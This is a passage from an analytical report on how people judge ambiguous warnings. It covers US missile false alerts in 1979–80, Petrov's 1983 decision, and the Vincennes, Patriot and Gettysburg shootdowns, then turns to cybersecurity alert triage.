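By the 1970s, American missile warning relied on infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars, which then tracked the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, calls this pairing a fundamental feature of the system and an important cross-check on ambiguous data. In practice the pairing worked much like a confirmation requirement, although a commander made the final judgement.

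Infrared satellites and radars are unlikely to produce the same false alarms. Natural events on the ground or in the atmosphere can resemble missile exhaust in satellite data. In October 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report, because it detects rocket exhaust and there was none.

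Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning would take several of the roughly 30 minutes that a Soviet land-based missile needed to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

Four command posts assessed the data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other posts. If NORAD reported land-based missiles, the other posts could look for the launches in the satellite data but could not examine the radar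 data themselves.

### The conference ladder

When ambiguous data appeared, the command posts discussed it in a conference call. These conferences had three levels, each with more senior people than the last. The counts below come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
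| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, officers held about 12 routine conferences a day and discussed a possible threat every two or three days. Some of the routine conferences dealt with changes to the sensors rather than false alarms. President Jimmy Carter joined a missile attack conference in October 1977, which the National Security Archive (2024) describes as an exercise with a simulated attack.

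Frequent practice can make people quick to recognise a false alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two occasions, on 5 and 6 March 1980, when test data entered NORAD's system as real. On the second, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Each time, NORAD convened a missile display conference, staff recognised the error, and no forces reacted. The errors were easy to recognise, though, because a general was monitoring both tests and everyone involved in the second had received 72 hours' notice.

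Operators also had plenty of experience with real rocket launches. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (1978) that the satellites recorded launches by the United States, the Soviet Union and others almost every day. Operators could learn from these how reliably a satellite detected a launch, but not what an attack looked like.

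A few threats were escalated further. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) says in the memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call, bringing in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The duty officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a real object, but it was a rocket body falling out of orbit, not a missile.

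The missiles were also real in March 1980, when Soviet forces launched several from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One had a possible impact area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles were landing in the Soviet Union. Odom thought convening it was prudent.

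Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a State Department (1979) memo that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. He gave no examples of careless behaviour by duty officers, and the alert counts do not show how carefully anyone checked the data. The October alert shows why complacency is difficult to distinguish from justified doubt. Experienced officers had good reason to doubt a single radar, but they also let the predicted time of impact approach without making the call that the procedure required. If the missile had been real, they would have used up most of the warning time. Odom nevertheless thought that a call would have given the president only uncertain data, from which he could not have made a confident decision.

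### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning screens displayed a full-scale Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The same attack appeared at the other command posts. The data came from a simulation that had entered the live system. Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure in months of testing. The cause might have been a human error, a computer error or both.

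Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the sequence in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and began alerting others and trying to verify it. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies, because they were also receiving data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars were working but had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that the warning centre was in contact with radar sites, which reported seeing no attack.

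The test data stopped after three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference. Brown says the conference judged the threat false within six minutes of the first alarm, while the Air Force Historical Foundation puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. The first figure may refer to the conference's judgement and the second to NORAD's formal statement.

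The defensive response began before officers had determined whether the warning was real. At least 10 fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles also received a preliminary warning.

Accounts conflict on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. Wright says bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert, and Kimball (2019) describes bomber and missile forces on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear forces. His statement could be consistent with a preliminary warning to the missile crews, but it would be hard to reconcile with bomber crews going to their planes. Brown had the commands'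 reports and wrote within two weeks, which favours his version, but he also had a reason to present the episode as reassuring.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

The June alerts came from a faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. NORAD continuously sent messages to test its lines, and the field for the number of missiles normally contained zeros. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

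The fault had appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody took any alert action. On 3 June it lasted much longer. The times in the next table come mainly from Brown's memo to Carter, the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980). They are measured from the first false display, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

| Minutes | What the screens showed | What people did |
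|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, soon rising to 200. Other posts: none | SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles, apparently from the early-warning radars | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| Soon after | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed | The Pentagon raised this to a threat assessment conference |
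| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

Strategic Air Command's screen cleared for a while during this sequence, and its crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department, the president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off. The watch officer held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the screens.

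Hart and Goldwater's interviews indicate that every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were seeing different things. The supposed missile landings were especially easy to disprove. Even so, the Atlantic Command added a false confirmation by reporting signs of submarine-launched missiles, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper (Budura, 1980).

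The threat assessment conference caused another alert measure, although by Hart and Goldwater's account the Pentagon's duty officer convened it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the backup centre's 2,020. A program that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat did not immediately catch this one, and SAC's crews again started their engines. NORAD quickly said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists the incident as a threat assessment conference.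 Brown's memo and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, both indicate that the response stayed one level below that.

SAC's crews started their engines on 6 June even though the same pattern of errors had caused a false alert three days earlier. They did not have to believe the warning to respond. SAC took such precautions even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. Starting an engine uses few resources and is reversible, so it can be the right response to an alert that is almost certainly false. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that the computer served only as a burglar alarm and played no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

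After June, SAC adopted a stricter rule. Its duty officer had previously alerted the crews at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC waited until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived. This rule would have kept the crews in their barracks on both June days. It would also delay them somewhat in a real attack. Brown also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

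### What the American records leave uncertain

The best-known story from these alerts shows how unreliable later accounts can be. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which would place the call in November 1979, and the Archive gave it that date in 2012. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June is more likely, because that alert began at about 2:30 a.m. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reproduces a press report that describes the November alert only as a morning one and says that top officials were not notified. Gates was retelling what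 Brzezinski had told him, and one of them may have combined the two incidents.

Documents from the time are better evidence, but most are officials' reports on their own organisations. Brown privately called the situation "very serious" and told Carter that the government should fix the system with a minimum of publicity. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged an outside commission because the military could not be left to review the problems alone. Several lines of that memo are still classified.

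### Petrov's decision

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alerts.

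The incident became public in the 1990s, when Petrov's former commander, Yuri Votintsev, described it. His account supports the outline of the story, including the false alert and Petrov's part in handling it. Petrov explained his reasons mainly in interviews years later. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) quotes him as saying, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also said he did not fully trust the new system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. At times he spoke of a gut feeling, and he said he had not been certain.

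These reasons are plausible, but the interviews don't show how much each one mattered at the time. The missing radar confirmation could have been weak evidence at first, since ground radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. It became strong evidence only as the minutes passed. Petrov may also have misremembered his reasons, as pilots did after the false engine fire.

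Petrov advised his superiors and could not launch a missile himself. If he had reported an attack, they would have decided how to respond. His report of a false alarm may have prevented a nuclear war, but his superiors might have dismissed the alert even if he had reported an attack.

### Good and bad reasons for disbelief

The American officers and Petrov were right, but that does not prove they reasoned well. No missile attack on either country has ever taken place, so an officer who dismissed every alert without looking at it would have had a perfect record, including in all 147 American conferences about possible threats in 1979 and early 1980. Among the cases here, such an officer would have been wrong only at Opana. The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. Opana and Petrov's case became famous because disbelief was disastrous in the first and correct in the second, while hardly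 anyone has heard of the other conferences.

A better way to judge a reason for disbelief is to ask whether the officer would still have had it if the attack had been real. By this test, a lack of detections from other sensors is a strong reason. If the Soviet Union had launched 1,400 missiles in November 1979, the satellites would almost certainly have detected them, and the officers would have lost their main reason for doubt. A lack of detections is informative only if the second sensor is working and has had time to detect something, so it mattered that Brown's memo described the satellites and radars as operating normally. Coincidence can also make this check unreliable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argues that a false alert could have had a worse outcome if Soviet missile tests had occurred at the same time.

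An implausible number of missiles is a good reason to disbelieve a warning only if the officer understands the enemy's plans. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, whereas one false alarm in ten would show five. Seeing five then reduces the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they would otherwise be. The one-in-100 figure is a guess about what an enemy would do, and other officers have guessed differently. Global Issues recounts that in January 1995, a single weather rocket from Norway looked on Russian radars like the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he activated his mobile nuclear command system in response.

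The random numbers of June 1980 were stronger evidence of a fault, because no attack would have produced different totals at different command posts. Hart and Goldwater were still worried, and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. Officers who had just decided that their computer was broken might have lost minutes changing their minds.

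Political calm is a reason to consider an attack unlikely, but it doesn't help an officer tell a false alert from a real one, because there could also be calm before a successful surprise attack. Wright thinks that low tension encouraged scepticism in November 1979. Tension was much higher by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but officers still rejected the alerts within minutes. It was also high when Petrov rejected his alert, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Low tension therefore cannot have been essential to their disbelief. American commanders in December 1941 expected war with Japan, but they thought it would begin in South-East Asia.

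Distrust of a new system doesn't help an operator distinguish a false alert from a real one. Petrov would have distrusted the satellites just as much during a real attack. Such distrust is a better reason to check other evidence than to dismiss an alert.

American nuclear policy includes a commitment to a human check but does not specify what information that person must have. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Attack warnings help inform that decision. A December 2024 law on artificial intelligence in nuclear command is narrower, since it refers to human action in carrying out the president's decision. In June 1980, SAC's controllers could compare the computer's missile count with data straight from the satellites. An officer who saw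 only the computer's count would also be in the loop, but would have no other data on the screen to check it against.

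## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

Air-defence crews sometimes have only minutes to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. If they shoot down the wrong one, investigators can question them and, in the best-documented cases, compare their answers with recordings of what the equipment detected. These comparisons show how a crew can believe something its own consoles contradict, and how equipment can fail without the crew noticing.

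### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, recorded the whole flight. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's testimony.

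The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. They were already in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield. They also had intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

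Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft. An operator labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran, including airliners. The label was therefore not evidence that this aircraft was a fighter.

About three minutes after Flight 655 took off, a petty officer reported a brief IFF reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Another crew member then tagged the contact "F-14" on a large screen. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The petty officer had to adjust his IFF set by hand to follow a moving contact, and he had left it pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use.

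Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of two American armed services, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The investigation supports only part of that account. Aegis correctly recorded the climb and the Mode III code, but it gave the crew no "civilian" label to override. Their position was still similar to that of the air-base commander who expects a drone, because they expected an attack and their best data fitted a harmless aircraft.

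### Reports of a descent

Flight 655 climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. But shortly before the captain fired, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship and gaining speed. The table compares the recorded altitudes with the altitudes four crew members later recalled.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude recalled (feet) |
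|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, as the first missile left | 12,950 | 7,800 (one operator); 10,000 and falling (another) |

Some of the false altitudes may have come from confused memories. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, but only 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The investigators concluded that one crew member was remembering that moment. Confused memories are unlikely to explain all of the false altitudes, because the captain, his air-warfare adviser and others testified that they had heard reports of a descent before the missiles were launched.

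Other operators in the same room had the correct altitude and read it out in their radio warnings to the aircraft. In recordings of these warnings, they give it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

The reports of a descent came mainly from the petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft. He said he used every gap on the internal voice circuit to keep his superiors informed, in case the boats distracted them. By the end he was reportedly shouting. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. The captain's adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would also have shown the climb. The adviser said afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything" and that he had reacted to people he considered reliable.

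Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached it independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the circuit, their agreement added no evidence that the coordinator was right.

### Scenario fulfilment

The gap between the recordings and the testimony was so large that the investigators asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. The two specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced of a scenario unconsciously rejects or distorts information that doesn't fit it. On this account, the coordinator became certain after the Mode II report that an F-14 was attacking, and he perceived a descent because an attacking fighter might well descend.

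This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and no recording could show what the coordinator was looking at or thinking. The investigators also suggested that he might have mixed up the altitude and range on his display, or that he might have called out only the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude. Even if the error began in one of these ways, a strong expectation of an attack could explain why nobody questioned it.

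The recordings show another possible source of confusion, a reused track number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, which soon changed to 4131 when a nearby American ship reported the same aircraft. A British warship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. In the last few minutes before the captain fired, someone on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed before the missiles hit was no more than about 385.

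The investigators found that the data link had not mixed up the two tracks, but someone could still have looked up the old number. The similar speeds could be a coincidence. The distant aircraft was also above 11,000 feet, so it cannot explain the memories of 7,800 feet.

### What the Vincennes crew could have checked

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The altitude was the easiest thing to check, since it took only a glance at a console. But the captain's large screens could not show it, and he relied on his operators to read the consoles.

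Other checks were less useful than they seemed. A petty officer consulted a timetable of civil flights when the aircraft appeared, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late. The crew also sent repeated warnings on military and civil emergency frequencies and got no answer. An attacker might have ignored the warnings, but an airliner could easily have missed them. Flight 655's pilot was probably too busy with take-off to monitor the civil frequency, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

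The aircraft's course was also weak evidence of an attack. It was flying almost straight at the Vincennes, but the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre line of the civil airway during the gun battle, so any airliner on that route would have flown roughly towards it.

The investigators listed 16 main reasons for the captain's decision, including the aircraft's course, low altitude and silence. Several of these would also have fit a late airliner that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas. A long list of such signs can make a crew feel sure without much helping them tell a fighter from an airliner.

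The crew also had reason to distrust signs that an aircraft was harmless. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and followed civil airways, and standing orders warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until it struck. Normal behaviour would do little to reassure a crew that took this warning literally, because it would expect such behaviour from both an airliner and an attacker.

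One officer saw that the contact was slowly gaining altitude, stood up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, which it was. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 identification.

About 18 miles away, two operators on the frigate USS Sides read the aircraft's Mode III code and judged it a routine civil flight. They recalled telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also considered the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. The correct identification was therefore available in time, but the Sides was not in the gun battle, and its crew gave their accounts after learning what the aircraft was.

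The captain of the Vincennes had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, and the ship's defences became less effective inside ten miles. The gun battle took up much of his attention as he waited. One gun jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

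General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought changes to the watch team had also in effect removed a double check on what the operators reported. The captain had made an experienced officer his air-warfare adviser, but that officer had to report to headquarters by radio as well, and a less experienced officer took over as the ship's own air-warfare coordinator.

After the shootdown, the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to study how training and better displays could help crews. In one experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to notice signs of stress and change how they coordinated, for example by offering information before being asked. These teams did better in simulated missions than teams without the training. Better coordination might have left the Vincennes crew more time to check, but it could also have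 spread the false report of a descent more efficiently.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted incorrect classifications, unlike the Vincennes crew, who believed something their equipment did not show. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and in early April another Patriot shootdown killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the system had identified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

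The crew that shot down the Tornado were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The track met every criterion for a missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

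The software classified objects by how they flew. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the factors the software analysed. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, and a descending Tornado could meet them. The second aircraft flying with the Tornado might have led the air-defence crew to doubt the classification, but the symbol on their display presented it as definite.

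The lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm that answer, so the people on the ground took it as a sign of danger. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power but appeared to its crew to be working normally.

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had. The Cove reports three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, while The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew had 60 seconds to decide. Both could be right, since the three minutes include the missile's flight. The crew also had few people to ask. FlightGlobal describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean without its normal communications. The term doesn't mean that the battery fired without a human decision.

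Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the RAF's board of inquiry had found several contributory causes, including the failure of the Tornado's IFF, overly wide criteria for classifying a target as a missile, and rules of engagement that did not do enough to protect friendly aircraft. These findings put much of the problem outside the control of the crew that fired, who had followed rules that led them to the wrong target.

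The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It found that Mode IV, the military's encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Friendly aircraft also outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Because up to about 60 Patriot units were watching, the board thought there might have been millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft.

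If there were three million such opportunities and the software made one mistake in a million, there would be three false alerts alongside the nine true ones, and 75% of alerts would be true. With one mistake in 100,000, there would be 30 false alerts, and only 23% of alerts would be true. The base rate was even lower for the symbol that the Tornado's crew triggered. The board's published summary mentions no attack by a real anti-radiation missile, and if there were none, every alert of that type was false.

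According to the board, the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, in which a slow decision could let a missile through. Patriot responded to all nine ballistic missiles, and the board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success. Trusting the system therefore worked well against the threat it was designed for, but it was dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying.

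John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns, criticised the Army for automating much of the operators' work without preparing them for the judgements they still had to make. Kahn and colleagues cite similar criticism of training that relied on rote drills. They also report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, and that the person confirmed it even though the track was wrongly identified.

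An operator can confirm a shot without checking the target. If the display shows only a missile symbol and there is no IFF reply, the operator has no evidence that the target is an aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training.

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's trust in Patriot with the Navy's preference for human decisions on Aegis ships. Both systems could identify targets and fire automatically, but the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each contact. Neither policy prevented mistakes, but the incidents were too few and the crews' situations too different to tell which policy is safer.

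Like other accident records, the incidents also don't reveal how often Patriot operators caught a false classification and held fire.

### USS Gettysburg

The Patriot crew queried the Tornado, received no reply, and took this as a sign of danger. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg also could not identify a friendly aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), but this time because of a fault in their own equipment.

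The Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group of warships. Shortly before two in the morning on 22 December, it fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation.

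The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The crew had reason to expect one. The carrier group had first struck Houthi targets only hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

Several systems that might have corrected the mistake were not working properly. The ship's IFF had malfunctioned repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes showing old information or failing to match replies with radar tracks. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also lost its connection many times. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

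The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. Several crew members later said that the system had often malfunctioned, but nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The watch therefore had no clear warning that a friendly jet might appear without the correct identification.

A fault in a ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system can make an operator greatly overestimate the chance that a contact is hostile. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a contact is a hostile missile rather than a friendly aircraft. When the IFF system is working, friendly aircraft fail to reply 5% of the time and missiles never reply. If the contact doesn't reply, the chance that it is hostile rises to 69%. But if the system is broken, no contact will appear to reply, so the estimate should stay at 10%. If the operator knows only that there is a 20% chance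 of a fault, the estimate should be about 32%.

The crew's expectation of an attack made this failure more dangerous. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the contact is hostile, getting no reply from an IFF set that she believes is working raises her estimate to 95%. She might feel that she had checked her suspicion against an independent system, even though the broken set gave her no information about the contact.

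In the false engine fire, pilots could find contradictory readings on other instruments. A missing IFF reply, however, looks the same whether the contact is a missile, the aircraft's transponder has failed or the ship's equipment has broken, so the crew had to know about the fault from some other source. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues already warned that IFF equipment might malfunction, but it told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply.

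The investigation found that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other people's calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. Ignoring the calls would mean that the crew rejected evidence against its belief, rather than never receiving it.

The ship's recent history made such confusion more likely. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. Although it was responsible for the group's air defence, it had not taken part in planning the strikes on the Houthis. A crew that knew when and where friendly aircraft were due back would have had more reason to question whether a contact near the carrier was a missile.

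Not everyone in the group was deceived in the same way, since someone was calling for a ceasefire. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a good one.

### Hindsight and blame

An early account of a shootdown can be badly wrong because it may repeat what the crew believed. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that the plane was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Investigators would have had much more trouble disproving his account without the Aegis recordings.

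The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, and accounts differ on which weapon brought them down. Until investigators establish who fired and what the operators saw, the losses are not evidence that anyone trusted or overrode an alert.

Even careful investigators have hindsight. They know that the aircraft was harmless, so a rising altitude or a civil transponder code seems more important to them than it may have seemed to the crew. If Flight 655 had been an F-14, an inquiry might have praised the same crew for disregarding the civil code. It is fairer to ask whether a check was quick, available and likely to give different results for a fighter and an airliner. Reading the altitude was clearly quick and available, but it could only partly distinguish the two. A descent would have been strong evidence against an ordinary departure, but an attacker could also have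 climbed.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the false altitude reports had mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true altitude. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his combat system. Recordings cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what the captain would have done without the false reports.

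The Vincennes inquiry largely excused the individuals involved. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by Navy personnel, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. One officer was criticised for not verifying what he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In a memo included in the US Department of Defense report, the defense secretary ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. The military was judging its own people after they had killed foreign civilians, and it had an interest in finding that they had acted reasonably.

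The Gettysburg investigation was much harsher, although nobody died. It called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy replaced him a little more than a month after the incident. Both captains had received bad information from their teams during a battle, yet the verdicts differed, so a finding of blame is weak evidence about causes. Such a finding may depend as much on who the victims were and what the service expects of its captains as on what caused the error.

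Public summaries can give an even narrower explanation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the ship and poor cohesion in the group. Its summary does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Another ship's captain could therefore have faced the same missing replies.

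## Studies of analysts in cybersecurity operations centres

Cybersecurity analysts deal with doubtful alerts all day, whereas an air-defence crew may meet one doubtful contact in a whole deployment. Nearly all of the analysts' alerts turn out to be harmless, so they expect the next one to be harmless too, and an alert about a real attack contradicts that expectation.

### From log to queue

A security operations centre is a team, either in-house or hired from an outside company, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. The team relies on logs, the records that computers, firewalls and other equipment keep of events such as logins and connections. Security tools check this activity against detection rules, such as one that looks for a machine contacting hundreds of others within seconds. Central software gathers the logs and the tools' alerts, applies further rules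 that link related events, and puts the resulting alerts in a queue.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff usually divide the alert queue. First-line analysts triage the alerts, closing those they think are harmless and escalating those beyond their skill or authority. Second-line analysts investigate in more depth and may block a connection or disable an account. Smaller centres often don't have these tiers.

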